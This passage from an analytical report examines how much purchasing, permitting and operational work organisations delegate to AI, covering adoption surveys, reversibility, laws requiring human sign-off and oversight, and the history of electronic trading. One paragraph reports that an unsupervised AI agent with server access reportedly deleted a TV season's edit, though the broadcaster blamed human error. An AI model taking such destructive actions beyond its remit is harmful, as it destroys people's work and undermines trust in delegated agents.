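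Companies may be able to install some security fixes more slowly. Of roughly 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. A company that could tell which flaws attackers were using would have time to test the fixes for the others, although attackers may start using one of those before it is fixed.

### Grids, phone networks and building sites

AI has a smaller role in putting physical designs into service, mostly in office work. Before a power plant or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, DC, announced a project with Google and Tapestry, a grid venture of Google's parent company. Its aim was to use AI to check applications and combine the planners' scattered data in one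 model. The AI's work here is drafting, because PJM's engineers remain responsible for the studies. Faster studies also don't reduce the time needed to build a substation.

Telephone companies delegate more to software. Since 4G arrived around 2010, mobile networks have adjusted some of their own settings, for instance by shifting traffic between masts or putting equipment into sleep mode at night. This is bounded autonomy, because the software acts within limits that engineers set, though much of it follows fixed rules and needs no language model. The TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from level 0 (run by hand) to level 5 (fully autonomous). Highly graded networks still need crews to replace broken antennas.

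On building sites, software can compare photographs with drawings and draft schedules or inspection reports for a manager to act on. Some self-driving machines have bounded autonomy over one narrow task, such as digging or driving piles within a marked area, while a person stands ready to stop them. Commissioning is harder to hand over to AI. At the solvent plant, an agent could compile the test records, but the commissioning engineer would still have to carry out the tests and judge the results.

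### What a company can undo

A company has less reason to check an action in advance if the action can be reversed cheaply. Suppose a bad software release costs $20,000 an hour and staff can roll it back in half an hour. If one release in a hundred is bad, a review that catches every fault is worth $100 per release, or about an hour of an engineer's time. Suppose instead that one order in a hundred is for the wrong transformer and replacing an installed one costs $3 million. A review that catches every such mistake is worth $30,000 per order, before counting the delay, which can be two years or more for a large transformer.

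Competition should therefore remove advance review of software well before it removes advance review of heavy equipment. Software companies can also release a change to 1% of users first and continue only if automatic monitoring finds no faults. In the example, if the monitoring catches every fault at that stage, the value of the human review falls from $100 to $1.

Rolling back a release doesn't always undo its effects. In December 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reversed a faulty change after about 25 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Banks, Shopify, Zoom Hit Again as Cloudflare's Second December Outage* (2025), but Indian stockbrokers had lost service during trading hours. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them needed repair by hand, and airlines cancelled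 flights for days.

Backups can fail too. The makers of a Swedish television show lost a finished season weeks before its release and, because the backup had failed, had to edit it again from the raw footage. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster blamed human error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

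Software that controls equipment should get the stricter treatment. The solvent company could restore the plant's old control program in minutes, but that would not recover any solvent lost down the drain if the new program had opened the wrong valve overnight.

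## Surveys and official statistics on adoption

Companies and agencies chose to publicise most of the deployments described so far, so these examples are weak evidence of how common such arrangements are. Surveys cover many more organisations, but their questions are usually about whether a company uses AI and seldom about what it lets the AI do.

### What procurement executives report

In March and April 2026, Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 213 heads of procurement and members of procurement leadership teams in North America, Western Europe and Asia-Pacific. All worked for organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to IT-Online, 23% said their organisation had fully redesigned its core purchasing processes, and 23% said it had fully redesigned purchasing jobs to account for AI. Only 18% said it had fully defined when AI may act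 alone and when a person must approve, the lowest share for any of the seven changes Gartner asked about.

The 18% is the share of companies that have settled where case-by-case approval ends and bounded autonomy begins, not the share that let AI buy things. It would include both a company that has decided its AI may never place an order alone and one that lets an agent spend up to $10,000. The other 82% may include companies whose AI only drafts, which hardly need such a rule, and companies whose agents already act without one. The 18% also represents only about 38 executives, 11 fewer than each of the 23% figures, so another sample could easily rank the seven changes differently.

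Gartner attributes 65% of the difference in the value companies get from AI to their "readiness", which includes these changes. The same executives reported both readiness and value, so those enthusiastic about AI may have rated both highly. Gartner also earns money by helping companies get ready, which is a reason to distrust its explanation more than its percentages, because a firm that wanted to exaggerate how much companies had delegated would probably not publicize the 18% figure.

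Expectations are much higher than any of these figures. IT-Online's *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* (2026) reports combined results from this survey and a second one: 63% of procurement leaders expect AI to improve purchasing significantly within three years, while 25% have redesigned jobs because of AI.

### Where technology buyers see a benefit

The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 chief information officers, procurement leaders and specialist technology buyers for a 2026 study. Most of their companies were testing or already using AI agents in technology purchasing. Respondents more often reported high value from internal gains, such as faster processing and less manual work, than from gains in dealing with suppliers, such as better terms or fewer rounds of negotiation.

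BCG's explanation is that gains from suppliers come later, because a company first has to redesign its processes. The choice of questions may matter too. BCG asked about six uses: finding vendors, writing requests for proposals, analysing contracts, analysing spending, monitoring risks and tracking suppliers' performance. These are mostly drafting, and an agent could do all six without making a supplier an offer.

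BCG also asked how much freedom the agents have, which most surveys don't cover. In the lowest of its three modes the agent only recommends, which is drafting. In the middle mode people approve "significant decisions", which is case-by-case approval for large purchases and may be bounded autonomy for small ones. In the highest mode the agent acts alone within limits, which is bounded autonomy. BCG reports that "a clear majority" of companies keep a human in control, so a sizeable minority may not.

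The obstacles respondents named suggest many of these people are actually checking the agents' work. The most common organisational barrier was trust in autonomous decisions, named by 71%, while 53% named accountability for what agents do. A European retailer complained to BCG that people still spend time validating the agents' output.

BCG sells the redesign it recommends. In a separate article, it warns that companies which delay will miss a competitive advantage, and estimates from its own modelling that agents could free 60% of buyers' capacity. Its July presentation, *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026), describes most organisations as still focused on AI assistants and isolated automation. This suggests less adoption than the claim that most companies are testing or using agents. Both could be true if most of the agents are in small trials, or if technology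 buyers are ahead of buyers of equipment such as pumps.

### How the question changes the answer

The US Census Bureau's survey shows most clearly how a question's wording affects reported AI use. Until November 2025, the bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and reported use almost doubled between surveys, according to TechInformed. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase comes from the new question.

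The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Yet NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which roughly 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI.

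Firm size probably explains part of the gap. The Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The Census question also covers only the previous two weeks, so it misses a company that uses AI once a quarter.

Surveys of workers give higher figures again, because employees use AI that their companies don't count. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% adoption rate among firms with the about 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work. Purchasing may follow the same pattern. Procurement Tactics' *AI Readiness in Procurement 2026 Report* (2026) claims that 47% of purchasing staff use AI every day, while 8% work in an organisation that has formally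 built it into operations. This survey deserves little weight by itself, because Procurement Tactics trains buyers and the result suits its business.

Survey questions about agents also vary widely in what they count as adoption. In Gartner (2025), 75% of managers of business software said they were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. A webinar poll by Gartner (2026) used a looser measure, and 93% of audit leaders reported "some level" of AI use. Webinar attendees are not a random sample, and a leader could answer yes if a single auditor used a chatbot to summarise documents.

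The broadest company survey comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which also advises companies on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. Scaling was most common in IT, where 12% of all respondents reported it. About 5% reported it in supply chain management, and about 5% in risk, legal and compliance work.

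The solvent company could answer yes to most of these questions even if its head of purchasing still read and signed every order. Using a chatbot to tidy up a clerk's email to the vessel maker is enough for a yes to the Census question, and a month's trial of an agent that collects pump quotes counts as piloting agents.

| What the organisation reports | Who answered | Share | Level of delegation |
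|---|---|---|---|
| "Some level" of AI use in auditing | Audit leaders, Gartner | 93% | Any, from drafting up |
| Piloting, deploying or has deployed some form of agent | Business software managers, Gartner | 75% | Any |
| Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | The same managers | 15% | Bounded autonomy or full delegation, partly only under consideration |
| Keeps a human in control of purchasing agents | Technology buyers, BCG | "Clear majority" | Drafting or case-by-case approval |
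| Scaling agents in at least one function | Large companies, Tinkoff and colleagues | 40% | Any |
| Scaling agents in supply chain management | Companies of all sizes, Tinkoff and colleagues | About 5% | Any |
| Has fully defined when AI may act alone | Procurement executives, IT-Online | 18% | None: a rule about where bounded autonomy starts |
| Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | US businesses, U.S. Census Bureau | 17–20% | Any, probably mostly drafting |

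No row gives the share of companies whose agents are allowed to commit them to a payment. The 15% comes closest, but it includes companies that were only thinking about it and covers all kinds of work. JAGGAER, which sells purchasing software, has compiled figures from other firms' research that fall just as steeply: 94% of procurement executives use generative AI at least weekly, 49% of purchasing teams run pilots, and 4% have deployed AI on a large scale, though those deployments could all be drafting tools.

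Spending is also a poor guide to how many decisions are made autonomously. IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reports Gartner's finding that 83% of 243 large organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning. Yet Gartner expects very few of them to make even a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030.

### What the Census figures add

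The Census data deserve the most weight on how widely businesses use AI, because they come from a public agency with nothing to sell and a far larger sample than the consultancies'. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a special set of AI questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. The response rate was only around 10%, so the results could be skewed if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other businesses.

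Sourcing was among the functions where businesses were least likely to use AI. Of the businesses that used AI, 41% used it for IT, the third most common function. That is about 7% of all businesses, so the share using AI for sourcing must be lower. Writing and editing was the most common use of generative AI among workers, at 85%. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to assist with tasks that people still did.

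The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports from the same survey that 10.1% of AI-using businesses in the United States had replaced an employee's task with AI within a six-month period. These businesses make up roughly 2% of all businesses, and most of them had replaced only a small number of tasks. The survey question is about labour, so the answers don't show whether anyone still checks the AI's work.

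### Federal inventories

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI. The 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. Some uses are in purchasing. The General Services Administration has listed the tool that checks published tenders for accessibility terms, and another called CALI that compares suppliers' proposals with a tender's requirements to help the officials who choose the winner. Both tools count as drafting because they prepare material for officials.

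An inventory cannot show how much of an agency's purchasing or permit work AI does, because each tool gets one entry whether it has ten users or ten thousand. The entries list a tool's purpose and whether it is in operation, but not how often officials reject its output. The Defense Department, the largest federal buyer, is exempt from publishing its individual uses of AI.

### Jobs

AI has shrunk the workforce at fewer companies than expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents at AI-using companies told McKinsey that they expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported such a decline. Now 39% expect one. If the ratio of reported to expected declines stays the same, about 17% will report one. Respondents most often expected cuts in service operations and supply chain management.

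The Census survey gives a much lower figure, with 2% of firms reporting AI-related decreases in employment. Its sample contains many more small businesses, and it asked about six months instead of a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report a decrease, though that correlation doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

Neither survey counts buyers, compliance officers or permit staff separately, so neither can show a decline among them. Official job statistics are also poorly suited to detecting one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a category for buyers and purchasing agents, but its category for compliance officers combines company staff who prepare regulatory filings with government inspectors and licence examiners, so a rise in one group could hide a fall in the other. Permit staff are spread across the categories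 for clerks, building inspectors and planners. The bureau's detailed yearly estimates also pool three years of responses, so a sharp fall in 2026 would show up only gradually.

A clear decline in headcount might have causes other than AI. Denver's planning department, for example, cut posts before its AI checker went live. A steady headcount would not necessarily mean that people still review purchases, because buyers can keep their jobs but stop reading what they sign.

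### Whether anyone asked about rivals

None of these surveys properly measures competition as a reason for removing a human step. Tinkoff and colleagues asked what companies wanted from AI and reported three aims: efficiency, growth and innovation. About 80% of respondents chose efficiency. But a company that cuts costs because a rival has lowered its prices would also choose efficiency, so this answer doesn't show whether a company was responding to competition or simply wanted to spend less.

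In 2019, the Census Bureau asked businesses that had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 why they did so. According to TechInformed's description of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that uses the answers, the most common reasons were to improve quality or reliability, upgrade outdated processes, automate labour and offer a wider range of products. Competition isn't among these reasons, but it could have prompted all four. The answers also predate today's language models.

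Gartner's Alicia Mullery says that technology leaders describe their executives as having a "fear of missing out", according to IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments* (2026). Her remark comes from conversations with clients, not from the survey of 2,002 technology leaders she was presenting. In another Gartner survey, 52% of 203 chief executives and other senior leaders named "aggressively deploying AI agents as employees" as a top way to speed up financial returns. This finding is about what leaders intend to do, and it doesn't show whether a rival prompted them.

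A better survey would ask buyers which approval steps they had dropped in the past year, how often those steps had led to a refusal, and whether a competitor had dropped them first. Economists could then compare industries with many rivals to those with few.

Earnings provide some indirect evidence on the competitive pressure to adopt AI. If AI gave its users a large cost advantage, their rivals would have to adopt it too or lose customers. But only 37% of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of chief executives reported no significant financial benefit, according to ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*. Profits could also stay flat because fierce competition made companies pass their savings on to customers,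 but that seems unlikely to be the main explanation so far, since most companies haven't yet scaled agents.

The survey evidence on purchasing is mixed. Among companies that used AI in a given function, respondents to the McKinsey survey most often reported lower costs in supply chain management. But the procurement executives Gartner surveyed found AI less valuable for purchasing costs than in other areas. Supply chain management also covers stock and deliveries, where better forecasts can save money without lowering suppliers' prices.

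Large companies' use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while smaller companies' use stayed at 22%. If pressure from large rivals were strong, smaller companies' use might have risen too. This is weak evidence against such pressure, because many small companies don't compete with large ones, and a year may be too short for customers to switch.

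## Laws that require a human to sign or decide

A company can't lawfully drop a review required by statute, unlike one required only by its own rules. Three kinds of law keep people in the process. An *identity rule* allows only a human to hold a post or use a signature. An *accountability rule* makes a named person answerable for a document's contents. A *decision rule* requires a person, or sometimes just an agency, to make the judgment. A decision rule protects a check directly, while the other two protect it only if the person who signs also reads what they're signing.

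### Identity rules

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rule book for US federal purchasing, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. Each holds a written certificate, usually called a warrant, that states the limits of their authority. *FAR Overhaul*, the shortened text that nearly all agencies now follow, keeps this rule. A deal made by anyone without that authority is an "unauthorized commitment" and doesn't bind the government unless a senior official ratifies it, which requires a fair price, available funds and a lawyer's agreement. For the smallest purchases, agency heads should give the authority in writing to individual employees or members of the armed forces. An AI agent is neither, so a supplier who accepted an order from an agent acting alone might never be paid.

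The rule doesn't guarantee that an officer reads each order. For years, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces, has used a rule-based program called PACE to compare quotes and issue small orders automatically. The legal authority for those orders still comes from appointed officers.

For drug filings, the FDA similarly requires each electronic signature to belong to one person, whose identity the company has verified, and nobody else may use it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. This rule prohibits an AI agent from logging in as the medical director, but it doesn't prohibit the director from clicking "approve" on an unread report. The same is true of the BankID login in Stockholm.

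Company law reserves some posts for people too. Fagan notes that Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons. But directors may rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust, and Fagan expects courts to treat a reliable algorithm similarly, since accountants aren't expected to redo a spreadsheet's sums by hand. A limited liability company may be able to operate without human managers. Its founder could sign an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's instructions, and then withdraw. A model statute dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, but Fagan thinks the founder could probably override that default in the agreement.

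### Accountability rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Both must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification is wilful.

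The US certification for wastewater discharge permits covers in more detail how a company prepared the document. A responsible officer declares, under penalty of law, that the company has a system to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information submitted". If the solvent plant were in the United States and an AI agent had compiled its figures with no staff involved, the manager could hardly sign that declaration truthfully. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote the certification long before AI agents existed, but it may protect the engineer's check better than many newer rules.

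An officer of the applicant must sign a nuclear licence application under oath or affirmation. NuScale's application ran to 12,000 pages, which would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read at three minutes a page. The officer therefore relies largely on other people's checks, and the oath provides less assurance if AI has replaced those people and nobody has tested how well it checks.

The rule on professional engineers' seals is the most demanding of these accountability rules. US states let licensed engineers seal only work they did themselves or had in their "responsible charge", which generally means direct control and personal supervision. Sealing drawings that someone else produced without such supervision is called plan stamping, and a state board can suspend the engineer's licence for it. In 2024 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a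 hypothetical engineer who gave AI-assisted drawings only a cursory review. It concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the software.

### Decision rules

The official who chooses the winner of a competitive federal tender must exercise independent judgment and document it. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026), a lawyer who represents contractors describes a protest in which a losing bidder alleged that an agency had relied on generative AI instead of its own evaluators. The bidder dropped the argument for lack of evidence, and no protest had yet led to a ruling on the question. At least one agency has tried to avoid the problem with a tender, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, that allows AI tools but reserves all final judgments for "duly appointed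 Government personnel".

Another FAR rule forbids agencies to hand *inherently governmental functions* to contractors. These functions include awarding contracts, deciding whether costs are reasonable and approving federal licences. The text of *FAR Overhaul* doesn't mention software, so the rule doesn't clearly ban agencies from letting AI do this work. An agency that rented an agent from a vendor to choose contract winners might break the rule, but it is less clear that an agency running its own model would. The revised FAR also tells purchasing staff that they may assume a practice is allowed if no law or rule addresses it, which favours agencies that want to use software where the rules don't mention it.

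A better argument for keeping people comes from a 1998 statute, which defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. But the FAR lets agencies authorise contractors to buy supplies within set price ranges, an arrangement with the same structure as bounded autonomy.

A 2023 amendment to NEPA lets a developer draft the environmental review document under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. Congress gave this duty to the agency rather than to a named official, so an office that used its own AI system to check a developer's AI-written draft could argue that it had complied. If both systems came from the same vendor, though, a judge might well find that the evaluation was not independent.

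### Contracts that no person reviewed

Private contract law, by contrast, mostly does not require a human to sign or decide. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. In both laws, "electronic agent" means an automated program.

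The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024, published with a guide as UNCITRAL (2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 5 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed its formation. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to take them, even when the outcome is unexpected.

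The model law makes one exception, which is that a party can't rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the solvent company's agent orders 200 pumps for a plant that needs two. A supplier who has seen the drawings probably can't hold the company to the order. But if the agent agrees to pay $10,400 for a pump when its secret limit was $10,000, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the company has to pay.

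These laws remove a legal obstacle to fully delegating purchasing to AI agents, but they don't encourage carelessness, because the company bears the cost of its agent's mistakes. They also leave other requirements for human involvement in place. According to UNCITRAL, the model law doesn't affect rules on how people may use automated systems, and a company can't escape a legal duty by blaming its software.

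### Human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The builder must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people are also meant to watch for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. But except for some uses of biometric identification, the Act doesn't require a person to confirm each result. A high-risk system could therefore run under bounded autonomy if a competent person could step in.

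Companies have no such duties yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review.

The other European limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR protects living individuals, so it doesn't cover a decision about the solvent company's permit.

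| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that bargains with a company | Not on the list | No |
| Agent that drops a self-employed supplier | Not on the list | Possibly, if the effect on the supplier is serious |
| Software that refuses a company's building permit | Not on the list | No |
| Software that refuses a homeowner's building permit | Not on the list | Yes, unless an exception applies |
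| Agent that selects job applicants | Yes | Yes, if nobody meaningfully reviews the rejections |
| AI safety component in a public water or power supply | Yes | Usually not |

So neither law requires a person to approve most of the purchases and permits that companies care about. But Mona's job interviews in Stockholm would probably count as high-risk once the duties apply.

National law may also limit automated decisions. Since 2017, Germany has allowed its authorities to issue a fully automated administrative decision only where another law permits it and the authority has no discretion. This rule could allow full automation of a standard rooftop solar permit with fixed criteria, but not of a permit that depends on whether a building suits its surroundings.

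### An examination or only a name

These rules differ in whether an unread signature would satisfy them:

| Rule | What the law asks of the person or agency | Would an unread signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer's warrant | Hold an appointment and ensure that legal requirements are met | The contract might still bind, but the officer would have failed in a duty |
| Electronic signature in a drug filing | Use one's own signature | Yes |
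| Certification of company accounts | Have reviewed the report | No |
| Nuclear licence application | Swear or affirm | Largely, if the contents are true |
| Engineer's seal | Personally supervise the work | No |
| Choice of a winning federal bid | Use independent judgment | No |
| Federal environmental review | Evaluate the document independently, as an agency | Unclear |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | No |

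Even where the law doesn't allow a person to sign without reading, somebody has to discover that the person didn't read. That can take a long time, as it did with American mortgage lenders. In many states, a lender that wanted to repossess a home needed a sworn statement from an employee with personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute, without checking most of what they said. The practice became known as robo-signing. Lawyers exposed it by questioning the signers under oath. In 2012, after many families had already lost their homes, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement that covered this and other abuses.

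In a more recent case, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, ProPublica reported in 2023. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, they would have taken 15,000. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. The claim on tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, that judges reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed seems to come from a lawsuit against a different insurer, UnitedHealth.

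European courts have been more ready to examine whether the person who signed really made the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's top court ruled the same year that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A homeowner could make the same argument against a permit office whose officers nearly always accept a program's recommendation.

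People who do read may still follow an AI's advice when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. All of them looked at the images and could disagree with the suggestions, so they would have satisfied a law that required an examination. A permit reviewer has more time, and has written rules to check against, which may help, but the experiment gives little reason to assume that expertise alone protects against bad advice.

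Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Few of the statutes above specify how long a review should take or require anyone to measure how many errors it catches.

Enforcing such a rule depends on records. Time logs exposed Cigna's reviews, but an official who pastes bids into an unapproved chatbot leaves no record for a losing bidder to find. US civilian agencies must identify "high-impact" uses of AI, which brings duties such as training and monitoring. Timm counted more than 50 AI uses in purchasing or administration in the agencies' 2026 lists, and only one was labeled high-impact. He says there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids qualifies, which is too strong, because the definition covers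 AI that is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety, and an agency can argue that its tool merely drafts. But when the Department of Veterans Affairs left the label off its chat tool on the grounds that it resembled a search engine, the department's own inspector general rejected that reason.

### Looser and tighter rules since 2025

The overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the largest recent rewrite of US purchasing law, still requires a human signature. President Trump ordered it in April 2025 to cut delays and costs. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary deviations, ahead of the formal rules. The public could comment until 23 July 2026 on the parts that contain the rules on signing and inherently governmental functions, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). By September the government had proposed eight of the twelve sets of rules,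 with no date for final versions, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Under the older codified text, *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), it is also the case that only officers acting within their delegated authority can bind the government.

The overhaul does make such rules easier to lose. In the temporary text, any section not required by statute expires after four years unless the council in charge of the FAR renews it. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) describes the proposed version more mildly, as a review with public input at least every four years. If sections expire automatically, a requirement that a human sign or decide could disappear because nobody argued for keeping it.

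The rules for environmental reviews have loosened in a different way. In 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew its government-wide regulations on the reviews, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a review should cover. Agencies must still evaluate the review document, but one that does this badly is now less likely to lose in court.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if the people affected can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Human review therefore moves from before the decision to after it, and happens only when someone affected complains. The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that a contract requires.

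Tighter rules have come mostly from US states and mostly concern jobs and health care. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes bills with human-in-the-loop provisions as a significant new trend since 2025. One such bill, passed in Washington state in 2026, requires a physician to review algorithmic decisions to refuse care. Unions support such laws partly to protect jobs, and that reason would apply equally to a purchasing clerk whose checks find no errors. None of these measures newly requires private companies to have a person approve their purchases.

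### Whether to require human review at all

In *Automation Rights* (2024), law professor Orly Lobel argues that many of these requirements do harm. She objects that lawmakers judge AI by its failures and seldom ask how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare AI with people on performance, reach, transparency, how easily errors can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where AI does better, she argues, the law should let people demand it and, in some cases, forbid a human to intervene. She adds that making a person the final decision-maker can reinforce irrational fears of the technology.

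Some of the evidence supports her. In Anthropic's trial, an automatic filter stopped many more dangerous commands than people did, so a law replacing the filter with human approval of each command would have made users less safe. A nominal approval also does harm beyond the wages spent on it, because it leads managers and customers to believe that somebody checked.

Lobel's argument depends on AI having proved better than people at the task, and for permits it mostly hasn't. In Seattle's test, the software missed faults that the city's reviewers caught. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud, in some cases with no staff involved. A later state review found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with about 44% of findings in which staff had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is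 a terrible rate for a process with human review. Lobel could fairly reply that the state should never have deployed the system, but once it did, removing people made the errors harder to stop.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree with Lobel that carelessly inserting a person solves little, but conclude that regulators should decide what the person is there to do and then regulate people and machines as one system. Besides catching errors, a person may explain the decision to those affected, take responsibility for it, or slow the process enough for others to object. An official who catches no more errors than software would fail Lobel's test of accuracy but could still be worth keeping for one of these other reasons. For example, a losing bidder can question a contracting officer's documented reasons in a protest.

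The person responsible can also be blamed for a system that other people chose. For example, the solvent company might give its environmental manager ten minutes to sign a 300-page filing that an agent wrote. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a person in the loop can't make up for poor design and that the law should shift liability to the people outside the loop. Here, those would be the agent's developer and the directors who set the ten-minute limit.

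Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. A permit office could test its oversight by planting errors, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies. If reviewers with the software's report caught no more faults than the software alone, the office would need a reason other than accuracy to keep the review. If they caught most of the faults the software missed, the office could show that evidence to a mayor who wanted to end the review.

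## What competition did to human steps in earlier automation

AI agents have handled purchasing and permit paperwork for only a few years, too short a time to tell how competition will affect the people who work with them. Earlier automation took over work in trading, flying, mortgage lending and pharmacy decades ago, and its effects on the people in those fields are known.

### Trading floors

In the 1980s most futures traders dealt by *open outcry*, shouting and signalling to one another in a pit. (A futures contract fixes the price of a later sale.) LIFFE, a London exchange, ran a busy pit for futures on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond. In November 1990 DTB, a new exchange in Frankfurt, offered an almost identical contract and matched the orders by computer.

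Electronic trading needed fewer people because a floor trade required a broker in the pit as well as the one talking to the client. Yet the electronic exchange DTB's share of Bund trading stayed at about 30% from 1992 to 1996, according to Cantillon and Yin's *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007). Traders prefer to deal where most others deal because a large order moves the price less there, and this favoured London's trading floor.

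A change in the law helped break the deadlock. At first, only firms with an office in Germany could trade on DTB. From January 1996, an EU directive let firms anywhere in the Union trade there by screen, while LIFFE's members still needed staff in London. Most of DTB's new members had not belonged to LIFFE, so LIFFE's trading floor lost out mainly because newcomers joined DTB, and less because its own members left.

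LIFFE's share fell from 70% in the summer of 1997 to about 30% the following March and 19% in April, according to The Independent. In June its traders held a minute's silence to mark the expiry of a Bund contract. The newspaper reported that LIFFE traded about 31,000 contracts that day, compared with 270,800 on DTB. LIFFE became an all-electronic exchange after a restructuring in 1999.

After the first six years of electronic trading, an observer would have expected the floor to survive. Slow early adoption of purchasing agents could mislead in the same way. But DTB also had an advantage unrelated to technology, since leading German banks had agreed in 1991 to support trading there. Cantillon and Yin also call their findings preliminary.

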